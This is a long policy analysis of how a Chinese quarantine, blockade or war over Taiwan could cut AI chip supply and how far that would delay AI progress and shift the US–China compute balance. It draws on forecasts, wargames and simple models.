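Each premise needs its own value of *h*. If the United States would join half of the conflicts that China starts over Taiwan, a 4% yearly risk of a Chinese attack implies a 2% yearly risk of a US–China war, or 18% over ten years. The supply premise is more fragile because a blockade could cut off chip supply without a landing. Both Metaculus estimates for a blockade imply a yearly risk of about 12%. If those estimates are right, the sea and air routes to Taiwan have only a 28% chance of staying open for ten years.

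Nobody knows how long advanced AI will take, so *T* is uncertain. The simplest solution is to calculate the risk for each possible date and average the results, weighted by how likely each date is. At a yearly risk of 4%, someone who thinks advanced AI is equally likely to take three years or ten would put the chance of a conflict before it arrives at about 23%.

The formula also uses the same risk for every year, but the US officials expect the risk to vary. If the risk is instead 1% in 2027 and 6% in every later year, the three-year risk hardly changes, at 13%, but the ten-year risk rises to 43%. A year without conflict in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that a long plan is safe.

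*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, is an early AI forecast that includes the risk of war. It lists ten conditions for AI that could do nearly all valuable work cheaply, estimates the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplies them. It gives a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as an example. Over 20 years, that implies a yearly risk of about 1.8%.

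War accounted for little of their pessimism, since leaving it out would have raised their overall estimate from 0.4% to only about 0.6%. AI progress since 2023 has made the 0.4% figure hard to defend, but their estimate for war doesn't depend on their technical estimates. It covers only wars bad enough to derail AI development, so it is also narrower than the Metaculus questions.

### Could the AI race cause a preventive war?

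All of these calculations treat *h* as independent of the plan, but the plan, or the race it belongs to, might change *h*. The usual worry is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should usually be some peaceful bargain that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that they sometimes fail to reach one because a rising state can't bind itself to honor today's bargain once it is strong enough to demand a better one. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when both sides have all the facts.

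In a simplified version of their models, everything in dispute is worth 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*₁ and a later war with the lower probability *p*₂. War would cost the declining state *c*_D and the rising state *c*_R, in the same units.

Attacking now is worth *p*₁ − *c*_D to the declining state. If it waits, the most that the rising state will later concede is *p*₂ + *c*_R, because beyond that point the rising state would do better by fighting. The declining state therefore attacks if *p*₁ − *c*_D is greater than *p*₂ + *c*_R, or equivalently if

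*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*_D + *c*_R.

The expected loss of power has to be larger than the total cost of the war. This version leaves out concessions the rising state could make now to keep the peace. Including them would make war less likely.

Suppose that the declining state has a 0.5 probability of winning a war today and that each side would lose 0.15 by fighting. If the state expects that probability to fall to 0.3, it stands to lose 0.2 by waiting. This is less than the two sides' combined loss of 0.3 from fighting, so it doesn't attack. If it expects the probability to fall to 0.1, it stands to lose 0.4 by waiting, so it attacks, even though its army and grievances are the same as in the first case.

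### Which side would expect to decline?

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that China has plenty of data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but too few advanced chips because of American export controls. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage in AI, they might look for a way to slow it down.

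The United States could also see itself as the declining side. Paparo's figures show Chinese forces growing fast, and Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Chinese developers have appeared to narrow the gap with American ones since May 2026. A United States that feared decline would have no reason to attack the island that makes its chips, but it might be more tempted to sabotage Chinese AI projects.

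China has several reasons to choose Taiwan as the target. One campaign there could cut off new chips to almost every American developer at once. The American response to an attack on Taiwan is also uncertain, whereas an attack on data centers in Texas would be an attack on the United States itself. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that Beijing might both take control of Taiwan and level the competition in AI. In the model, the value that China places on Taiwan itself has the same effect as lowering the cost of war.

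Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. An attack would do less damage to American AI once it had, so a Chinese government that wanted to cause such damage would have a reason to act before then. Building fabs and packaging plants in Arizona should eventually make Taiwan a less useful target, but it could make the years before they are finished more dangerous. Those years include 2028, when US officials already expect the political risk to rise.

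### How strong is the argument?

The model can also be used to calculate how likely Chinese leaders would have to think a US breakthrough in AI was before they attacked for this reason. In the second example, China's chances fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If that happens only when the United States achieves a breakthrough, Chinese leaders who give the breakthrough a probability of *q* expect to lose 0.4 × *q* by waiting. This is larger than the 0.3 cost of war only if *q* is above 75%.

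There is little sign of such confidence. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick find it debatable whether Xi and other top leaders think artificial general intelligence is imminent, and suggest that Beijing may be betting that the hype is overblown. In 2025 China seemed more interested in applying AI in fields such as robotics than in racing to build general intelligence.

An attack would also have to prevent enough of the shift in power to be worthwhile for China. American companies would keep the chips they had already installed, and Sosis thinks the United States might preserve much of its advantage in computing power because China also depends on Taiwan for chips. If destroying Taiwan's fabs prevented only half of the shift, China would avoid a loss of 0.2 but incur a loss of 0.3, even if it were certain the breakthrough was coming.

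The numbers are invented, and a government that valued Taiwan highly enough would attack in any of these cases, but it might well attack without an AI race too. For AI to make the difference, Chinese leaders would need to be close to attacking already, or nearly certain both that they were losing the race and that an attack would change the result. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't claim that either is true today. They expect politics to remain the main consideration and note that China's weak economy and doubts about the PLA's readiness give Xi reasons to be cautious.

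Some fears of decline are unrelated to AI. Sosis suggests that Beijing may see the next few years as a window to act before slower growth and an aging population reduce China's power relative to America's. The same inequality applies to this case, but an agreement on AI would not change the numbers in it.

### The silicon shield

A more hopeful theory, known as the "silicon shield," is that Taiwan's chips protect the island because both China and the United States would lose too much if a war stopped production. In the model, the shield increases the losses from war.

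American export controls have made Taiwan's chip industry less of a deterrent to a Chinese attack. China has less to lose if the factories are destroyed because it can't buy their best chips, but the United States and its allies still have a great deal to lose. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick therefore fear that the factories could become a target.

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the theory is wrong about how the protection works. They report from their own study that trade still deters military conflict, but that what countries trade matters more than how much. Russia sold large amounts of energy to Europe and invaded Ukraine anyway. It then found other customers, and the disruption was manageable. An invader can also capture and use oil, gas and farmland.

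Pham and Scholten argue that advanced chips are different because no country can make them alone. TSMC needs lithography machines from the Netherlands, specialty chemicals from Japan, and design software from several countries. If TSMC could make chips with only Taiwanese inputs, an invasion would be more attractive, since China could seize the fabs and run them. Instead, China would capture machines that it couldn't supply or maintain. The deterrent therefore comes from chokepoints in the supply chain, where one firm or country controls an input that nobody can replace.

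This is a good argument against invading Taiwan to take its chip industry. It is a much weaker argument against an attack meant to deny chips to the United States, because that attack succeeds even if the fabs never run again. In that case, the fragility Pham and Scholten describe would help the attacker.

Pham and Scholten discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade encourages peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Export controls already stop Chinese companies from buying the best lithography machines and accelerators, so threatening to cut off these goods has little force left, although China still depends on foreign suppliers for much else.

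The historical evidence is inconclusive. Even if countries linked by chokepoints have fought less often, this may be partly because such links tend to form between countries that were already friendly. There is also no earlier case in which one island made nearly all of the hardware for a technology that two nuclear powers considered decisive. Taiwan's chips probably discourage some kinds of attack, but it would be unwise to lower *h* very much because of them.

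### What if Beijing's aims have little to do with AI?

Sherry Hsiao has a different objection to both the shield and the target arguments. She argues that AI is changing Taiwan's importance to Washington more than its importance to Beijing. China's leaders want control of the island regardless of any economic benefit. They treat it as part of the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation," and Xi has tied his personal legacy to achieving it in his lifetime.

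The proposal to stop Chinese firms from using TSMC, which Hsiao also cites, is a reason to doubt that China would invade to capture the fabs. But cutting those firms off would leave China with less to lose if the fabs were destroyed. It also would not reduce American dependence on Taiwan, so denying chips to the United States would remain a motive.

Hsiao's main point is still persuasive. The US officials who expect more danger from 2028 cite an election, not chips. Most of the yearly risk probably comes from politics that an AI plan can't influence. AI would add to that risk, a little at first and perhaps more if Chinese leaders became convinced that they were about to suffer a permanent loss.

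Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the yearly risk of conflict is normally 4% but doubles to 8% in the last three years before advanced AI arrives, as its importance becomes obvious. The total risk over a ten-year plan would then rise from 34% to about 41%. The risk over a three-year plan would nearly double, from 12% to 22%, because the whole plan falls within the dangerous period. A short plan would still be safer, but one that is short because it involves racing ahead of China could lose much of that advantage by frightening Beijing.

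## How much chip supply would a blockade or war remove, and for how long?

A Chinese quarantine of Taiwan lasting a few weeks would probably delay chip deliveries without stopping the fabs. A blockade would stop exports on the first day and most production after about two months, when the island's coal ran out. A war that wrecked the fabs would cut off nearly all new AI accelerators for at least about two years, and perhaps most of them for a decade.

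Fabs need continuous electricity, imported gases and chemicals, spare parts, specialist engineers and a way to get finished chips off the island. A blockade or war would cut these off at very different speeds. China could stop cargo flights in a day, while coal stocks would last for weeks. The effect on supply also depends on whether chips are delayed or never made. If a fab keeps running while the airports are closed, customers receive the stored chips afterward, but a fab without power for a month loses that month's production.

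### A quarantine of weeks

Taiwan imports more than 97% of its energy. According to the Taipei Times, it gets about 43% of its electricity from natural gas and 35% from coal, and both arrive by sea. The gas travels as a supercooled liquid (LNG) that is hard to store. In early 2026 Taiwan had only 10 or 11 days' supply of gas, while Japan holds roughly two months' worth. Taiwan's coal would last about seven weeks.

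A quarantine could therefore do a lot of damage by turning away only LNG tankers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise called "Energy Siege" in which cyberattacks and administrative measures slowly turned into an undeclared energy quarantine, which China then prolonged (FDD 2025). According to Fox News, FDD concluded that such a quarantine could halve Taiwan's power generation within weeks, forcing its leaders to choose between supplying electricity to hospitals and to chipmakers.

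Taiwan's electricity supply could plausibly fall by half, since gas provides 43% of it, but the choice need not be so stark at first. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so half the normal supply would still be several times what its fabs need. During the Iran war, a Taiwanese official promised that chip plants would have stable power, according to the Daily Herald. Whether the government could keep that promise while homes and other factories lost power would depend on politics, and the answer might change from week to week.

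China could also extend the quarantine to cargo flights. In a Bloomberg Economics (2026) scenario, Chinese patrols make pilots disclose their cargo or land in China for inspection. An airline carrying Nvidia's best accelerators could hardly agree to land in China, because American export controls forbid sending them there. The flights would probably stop, and the chips would stay in Taiwanese warehouses until the quarantine ended.

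### The Hormuz test

In 2026 Taiwan lost much of its usual fuel supply without any Chinese involvement, when the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Taiwan had relied on Qatar for about 34% of its LNG, compared with 14.5% for South Korea, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). Qatar was also a major source of helium for chipmakers in both countries. In mid-March, Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026) warned that Taiwan would struggle to meet its gas needs unless the fighting ended quickly.

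TSMC doesn't seem to have lost any output. In April its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company bought helium from several regions and had safety stocks. The government had secured enough LNG to last at least through May. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang reported that April–June revenue rose 12% from the previous quarter, to $40.2 billion. Higher prices can raise revenue without more chips, but TSMC was also using more of its capacity than before.

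Simorre (2026) writes in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* that Taiwan's public energy companies bore significant extra costs, and expects the island to turn to American LNG, nuclear power and, for a while, coal.

The episode is good evidence that the fabs can survive the loss of a supplier. A quarantine could cut off every supplier that ships by sea, because the Chinese coast guard could turn back a tanker from Texas as easily as one from Qatar. Stocks of helium would help in either case. A Bloomberg Economics analyst told the Daily Herald that if helium had stayed scarce, chipmakers might have reserved it for AI chips, which earn higher margins. AI developers might therefore be among the last customers to feel a shortage of materials.

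### A blockade of months

The most detailed public study of a blockade is *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. It describes 26 wargames set in 2028. In 21 of them, the researchers fixed how far each side would escalate and simulated 20 weeks. In the other five, outside players, including retired officers and former officials, decided how far to escalate. Two of those five games ended in a general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

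For each week, the researchers estimated how many merchant ships Taiwan could find, how many would get past Chinese forces, and how their cargo would affect electricity, industry and food. They also modeled a scenario in which nothing got through. In that scenario, gas ran out after about ten days, and by week 3 Taiwan was generating 73% of its normal electricity. The fabs kept working because the researchers gave them priority over most other industry. In week 9 the coal was gone, generation fell to 24% of normal, and chip production stopped.

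Chip output doesn't fall in proportion to the power supply. In the model, when generation drops to 40% of normal, chip and electronics plants lose 44% of their electricity because homes get priority. At 20%, the plants keep only 8% of their electricity, and nearly all production ends.

The next table shows how much electricity Taiwan had in some of the games. The coast guard boardings resemble a long quarantine, while the submarine and convoy games simulate full blockades.

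| China's action | Response | Electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan stays in its own waters | Below 50% by week 9 |
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan's military attacks the boarders | Low of 61%; normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan stays in its own waters | About 30% from week 8 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | About 80% for six weeks; a third by week 10 |
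| Open attacks on ships at sea | US Navy escorts convoys | Low of 35%; restored within 20 weeks |

The first row may be the most worrying because only 13% of the merchant ships reached Taiwan even though China fired no shots. The convoys in the last row worked, but the coalition lost over a hundred merchant ships and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025).

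Some of the model's assumptions favor Taiwan. It includes a nuclear plant that provided about 6% of Taiwan's electricity but closed in May 2025. Without that plant, generation in week 9 of a total blockade would be closer to 18% than 24%. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* points out that China could also bomb Taiwan's stored fuel. Even a brief power interruption can ruin wafers that a fab is processing, so rationed power that a steel mill could use might be useless to TSMC.

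Other assumptions could be too pessimistic. In a version of the total blockade scenario where Taiwan had stored two more weeks of fuel and planned its rationing, the worst effects came about three weeks later, and the fabs were still working at half their normal rate in week 12. In a more optimistic model by an analyst named Chao, described in Domino Theory, the reserves planned for 2027 and a large increase in renewable energy would supply about a third of normal electricity use for a year. Chao thinks wartime demand could fall by 70%, roughly to the level of that supply. But the model depends on renewable energy targets that Taiwan may miss.

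Fuel would be a bigger problem than chipmaking materials. The materials are light enough to fly in, so Cancian thinks production could continue if the fabs had priority for power and water and planes could still carry chips out. Airlines would also need permission to carry hazardous gases and chemicals, or military aircraft would have to carry them. An airlift couldn't replace fuel ships, though. CSIS estimates that 860 flights a day would keep the population alive but leave Taiwan with perhaps 20% of its electricity.

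A full blockade would also close the air routes, so chip exports would stop about two months before production did. Bloomberg Economics expects customers' inventories to run out within weeks.

### A war that damages the fabs

An invasion would threaten both the fabs and their power supply. Bloomberg Economics expects China to begin with missile strikes. Taiwan is so densely built up that many military targets are close to industrial sites, so the fabs could be damaged even if nobody aimed at them. Cyberattacks or strikes on the grid could cut their power. CSIS found that Taiwan would struggle greatly to restore electricity if China bombed its grid the way Russia has bombed Ukraine's, because Taiwan has no land borders through which neighbors could send help.

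A war could stop production at a fab without hitting it. Vibration and dust can ruin its machines, which position patterns to within a few nanometers. The foreign engineers who maintain the equipment would leave, and local staff might not come to work under bombardment. TSMC couldn't easily rely on its sites abroad, because 87% of its employees work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis.

The fighting would also affect chipmakers elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China would stop exporting its own older chips and that ports in Japan and South Korea would lose capacity. Factories outside China that make advanced electronics would then lose 75% of their output, compared with 60% in a blockade.

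### The cost to the world economy

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP, and that a blockade would cost 5.3%. The US economy would shrink by 6.6% in the war and 3.2% in the blockade, and China's by 11% and 8.9%. Both scenarios last a full year to make them comparable, although the economists think a war might last a few months and a blockade less than a year. They also assume the war stays conventional and neither power attacks the other's homeland.

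Estimates of the economic loss depend heavily on how easily companies could do without Taiwanese chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a factory's output falls in proportion to its chip supply, so a carmaker with 30% fewer chips builds 30% fewer cars. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss from a war would exceed 15% of world GDP. At the low end, Cancian cites a 2022 Rhodium Group estimate of about $2 trillion for a blockade without lethal force, which Rhodium calls a minimum.

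Neither number measures the loss of AI hardware well. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, based on 2024 capacity, but that category is much broader than AI accelerators. Accelerators depend on Taiwan for nearly all of their advanced packaging, so the loss would be closer to 90% or more. Bloomberg Economics also warns that its model may understate a crash in AI stocks and investment.

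### Could China capture working fabs?

An invading army would have little chance of capturing a leading-edge fab and keeping it running. Even if the engineers stayed and ASML didn't disable the machines, the fab would soon run short of foreign parts and chemicals. Chinese engineers have experience with older lithography machines but have never run a commercial fab that uses extreme ultraviolet machines.

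China would have a better chance of keeping the fabs running if Taiwan gave in to a blockade, because they would be intact and most of the staff would still be there. Production could continue for as long as the spare parts lasted, or much longer if foreign suppliers kept working with TSMC. The US government would have to decide whether to let them, and Bloomberg Economics suggests that it might extend its export controls to the island even after a peaceful unification.

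Failing that, China could still benefit from older fabs, such as those of the Taiwanese firm UMC, which use equipment that Chinese companies know better. Chinese chipmakers could also learn a lot from TSMC's machines, records and remaining staff, though they would need years to turn that knowledge into chips. None of this would help TSMC's current customers in the United States unless Beijing chose to sell to them.

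### What could factories elsewhere make today?

TSMC's Arizona plant is the most useful alternative because it already makes the generation of chips that Nvidia's current processors use. Its first fab runs the company's 4- and 5-nanometer processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. A second fab there should start producing 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, and another in Japan is due in 2028.

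TSMC's output in Arizona is unclear. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* gives an initial capacity of 10,000 wafers a month, with a target of 30,000. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) gives a figure of 90,000 to 100,000, which is hard to believe for a site with one working fab. TSMC reports a total capacity of over 17 million wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month, so 30,000 a month would be around 2% of that.

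Even 2% could supply a lot of AI processors. If Arizona made 20,000 wafers a month for AI alone, with 50 good dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, that would be enough for 500,000 accelerators a month. But those wafers still need packaging in Taiwan, and the packaging plants planned for Arizona are unlikely to help much before 2028. Until then, a blockade would leave few places to package Arizona's wafers.

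Intel and Samsung could take some of the work, but both have their own products to make and little capacity to spare. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) estimates that Intel's newest Arizona fab probably peaks at about 40,000 wafers a month, and that TSMC's 2-nanometer lines alone will reach about 90,000 by the end of 2026. Both numbers are rough. Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea, and the Japanese start-up Rapidus plans to begin mass production in 2027.

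Switching chip suppliers is far harder than switching oil suppliers. A chip designed for TSMC's process can't be made in another company's fab without a redesign, which usually takes a year or more. Buyers who switch chips may also have to change their software and recertify their products, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026).

Memory supply is less vulnerable because most of it comes from South Korea, but it still partly depends on Taiwan. TSMC lists the base dies of high-bandwidth memory, the bottom layer of each stack, among its 3-nanometer products. Korean factories also need imported fuel, and Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) describes how much of it comes through Hormuz. A war near Korean ports would disrupt these factories more than a blockade confined to Taiwan.

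### How long would recovery take?

Published estimates of recovery time range from a few months to more than a decade, mostly because they cover different kinds of damage. If the fabs survive a blockade but stand idle, Bloomberg Economics expects restarting exports to take months. Engineers would have to clean and recalibrate the machines, and a new advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab before packaging.

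If a war destroyed fabs in Taiwan, their capacity would be lost until replacements were built. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that fabs in Taiwan had taken an average of about 650 days, or roughly 21 months, from the start of construction to production. The American average was about two years, but TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three. These figures are for single fabs built in peacetime, when their owners could order equipment as they needed it.

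Replacing most of Taiwan's industry would take longer because everyone would need the same machines at once. ASML has been selling around 50 extreme ultraviolet machines a year, and TSMC probably owns well over 100. Even if ASML sold to nobody else, it would need at least two years to replace them.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gives a longer figure of five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and reach high volume, and says there are "no shortcuts." After a war, TSMC could skip the development stage if enough of its engineers and records survived. If they didn't, another company would have to learn how to produce advanced chips with few defects, which is the hardest part of the business. That is why estimates reach a decade, the time Cancian thinks it could take to build comparable fabs elsewhere.

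A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose Taiwan provides a share *s* of the world's AI accelerators, its production stops for *D* months, and output then recovers at a steady rate over *R* months. The loss, measured in months of normal world output, is

*s* × (*D* + *R*/2).

The ramp counts for half its length because output averages 50% of its normal level during the recovery. The table uses 90% for *s* and excludes any growth in capacity elsewhere. The durations are illustrative.

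| Case | Fabs stopped | Recovery | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week quarantine, fabs keep their power | 0 | 0 | None, though chips may be six weeks late |
| Four-month blockade, coal runs out after two | 2 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| War, engineers survive and rebuild | 2 years | 3 years | 38 months |
| War, other companies start almost from scratch | 3 years | 7 years | 70 months |

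In the blockade case, more than half of the loss comes after shipping and flights resume. Ending the blockade a month earlier would directly save about 0.9 months of output, and perhaps more if the fabs never had to shut down completely. The estimates for war are much less certain. New capacity in the United States, Japan and South Korea would reduce the loss, but a long war that also disrupted those countries could increase it.

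## What would the loss do to AI progress and to the balance between the United States and China?

Losing Taiwan's chips would slow AI progress without stopping it, because the chips already in data centers would keep working. If 90% of new supply disappeared for two years, AI might be 10 to 21 months behind where it would otherwise have been. The United States would start with several times as much AI computing power as China and probably keep a lead for some years. But China would lose less of its future supply, and it could overtake the United States in the early 2030s if nobody replaced Taiwan's factories.

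### Installed chips and new ones

A blockade or war would cut the number of new AI chips added each year (the compute flow). Most of the chips already installed (the compute stock) are far from Taiwan, and their owners would have little reason to switch them off. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate that an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, needs about $1,000 of electricity a year. Renting one for a year costs more than $15,000.

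If the stock normally triples each year, it grows from 1 to 3 after one year and to 9 after two. If a war removes 90% of new supply, as the previous section assumed, the stock gains 0.2 in the first year instead of 2, and reaches 1.2. If the surviving factories make the same amount again in the second year, it reaches 1.4.

The stock of AI computing power did triple in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In its latest measurement, from October 2026, Epoch AI found slower growth, with the computing power added each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If these additions keep growing at that rate, the stock eventually will too.

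| Normal yearly growth | New supply lost | Stock after 1 year | Stock after 2 years | After 2 years with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 90% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 3-fold | 50% | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2.5-fold | 90% | 1.15 | 1.3 | 6.25 |
| 2.5-fold | 50% | 1.75 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

If 90% of supply were lost and output stayed flat, the world would need ten years to add the chips it had expected to add in one. Factories outside Taiwan would try to expand, but even if their output doubled in the second year, the stock in the third row would reach only 1.45.

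A short blockade is much less serious. The four-month blockade in the previous section eliminated 4.5 months of output. At 2.5-fold growth, that would leave the stock about three months behind schedule after one year. After two years it would be about one month behind, provided the factories had returned to their planned output by then.

### Who would get the remaining compute?

AI developers could keep adding compute for a while even if the world's total stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10% to 15%. A company with that share could triple its compute by outbidding other users. Some compute is already moving between companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part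 of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

This cushion shrinks as the leading developers' share of the world's compute grows. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples, use about 80% within five years. A cutoff might therefore take less time to hurt them if it came in 2030 than if it came in 2027.

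Armed forces would also want more compute for intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and a government at war could take it. Taking it from research would slow progress further, while consumers would notice if it were taken from them, but research might not suffer much. Even without a war, Epoch AI expects a compute crunch to raise prices for the best models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. Smaller models are improving quickly, so these users would not necessarily get worse AI than they have today.

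Chip aging would matter little at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty with commentary, puts the life cycle of AI chips at only a few years, while Epoch AI puts it at several years and notes that the exact figure is controversial. When a stock of chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old and only about 6% is more than three years old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, only that 6% would retire in the first two years of a cutoff, but 40% of the stock would be gone by the end of the fourth year and all of it by the end of the fifth. Owners would probably keep chips longer, since one reason to retire a working chip is that a better one is available.

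A fall in investment would do most of its damage during the recovery, because cloud companies couldn't buy new accelerators until somebody was making them again. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and already takes up most of the biggest cloud companies' operating profits. A world recession would shrink those profits just when the industry needed money for new fabs and packaging plants. Some weaker cloud companies might fail, but somebody would buy their chips.

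### From missing chips to months of delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a way to estimate how long a loss of compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by "time horizon," the length, in hours of human work, of the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

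In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, *A*. Researchers improve *A* by running experiments, at a rate

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is the compute used for experiments. The constants *β* and *λ* are positive, and a larger *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. In the long run the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Both sources of progress then depend on compute, so if compute growth halves, growth in time horizons halves too.

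Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

That is a gradual slowdown, but the same rule can be applied to a war. If 90% of new supply were lost, a stock that normally grows 2.5-fold a year would grow to only 1.3 times its starting size after two years. It would normally reach that size in about three and a half months, so AI would be roughly 21 months behind.

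The rule probably overstates the delay from a sudden cutoff. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would go on finding better algorithms, though more and more slowly, and the long-run formula leaves out that transition. A simple alternative is to assume that half of normal progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms, as *AI 2027* did. If the stock normally grows by a factor *g* each year but reaches only *S* after *T* years, and algorithmic research runs at a fraction *a* of its normal pace, the delay in years is

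*T* − ½ × (ln *S* / ln *g* + *a* × *T*).

The table gives the delay after two years for a normal growth rate of 2.5.

| Algorithmic research | 90% of new supply lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Slows as much as compute growth | 21 months | 12 months |
| Runs at half its normal pace | 16 months | 12 months |
| Runs at its normal pace | 10 months | 6 months |

At a 90% loss, each further year without a recovery would add another 5 to 11 months of delay. The delay would be shorter for a developer that took over other users' compute.

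Which row is closest to the truth depends on whether researchers can substitute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, compute and research labor are strong substitutes, which would put the delay near the bottom of the table. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra labor achieves little without extra compute. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which model is right, and these companies' compute was generally growing fast during that decade.

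### How far AI already automates AI research

AI systems now do part of this research labor themselves, which could make a late cutoff very different from an early one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress could accelerate without more chips or human staff. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI can find better algorithms, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%.

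In their calibration, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the figure at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and find that it has been rising. If a cutoff came while the figure was still below 15%, progress on a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow. Once the figure had reached 15%, progress could speed up even without new chips, until something else became the bottleneck.

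That bottleneck might well be compute, because automated researchers need chips to run on. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That growth could not continue for long on a fixed stock of chips. During a cutoff, a laboratory would have to divide its chips between running automated researchers and running their experiments.

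### What China has now

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organizations have access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, an eighth of the world's total at the end of 2025. The 90% range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, but a separate estimate, based on what Chinese AI models need for training and use, also came out near 2.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Likely effect of a US–China war |
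|---|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1.03 million | Mostly lost at once |
| Chinese-designed chips | 0.90 million | Keep running |
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | Keep running, without the maker's support |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | Keep running, with few replacements |

Losing the rented compute would leave China with about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly eight times what China would have left, without counting any other American company. Chinese compute also seems to be spread over smaller sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's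 Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The case that the United States keeps its lead

The gap in production is even wider than the gap in installed chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and the stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei might still make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

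A war would also cut off China's other sources of chips. Baram Sosis, in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, expects the United States to stop all chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. Even without a crackdown, smugglers would have far fewer new chips to divert. Sosis thinks that if each side then disabled the other's fabs, America's larger stock of chips might give it the advantage.

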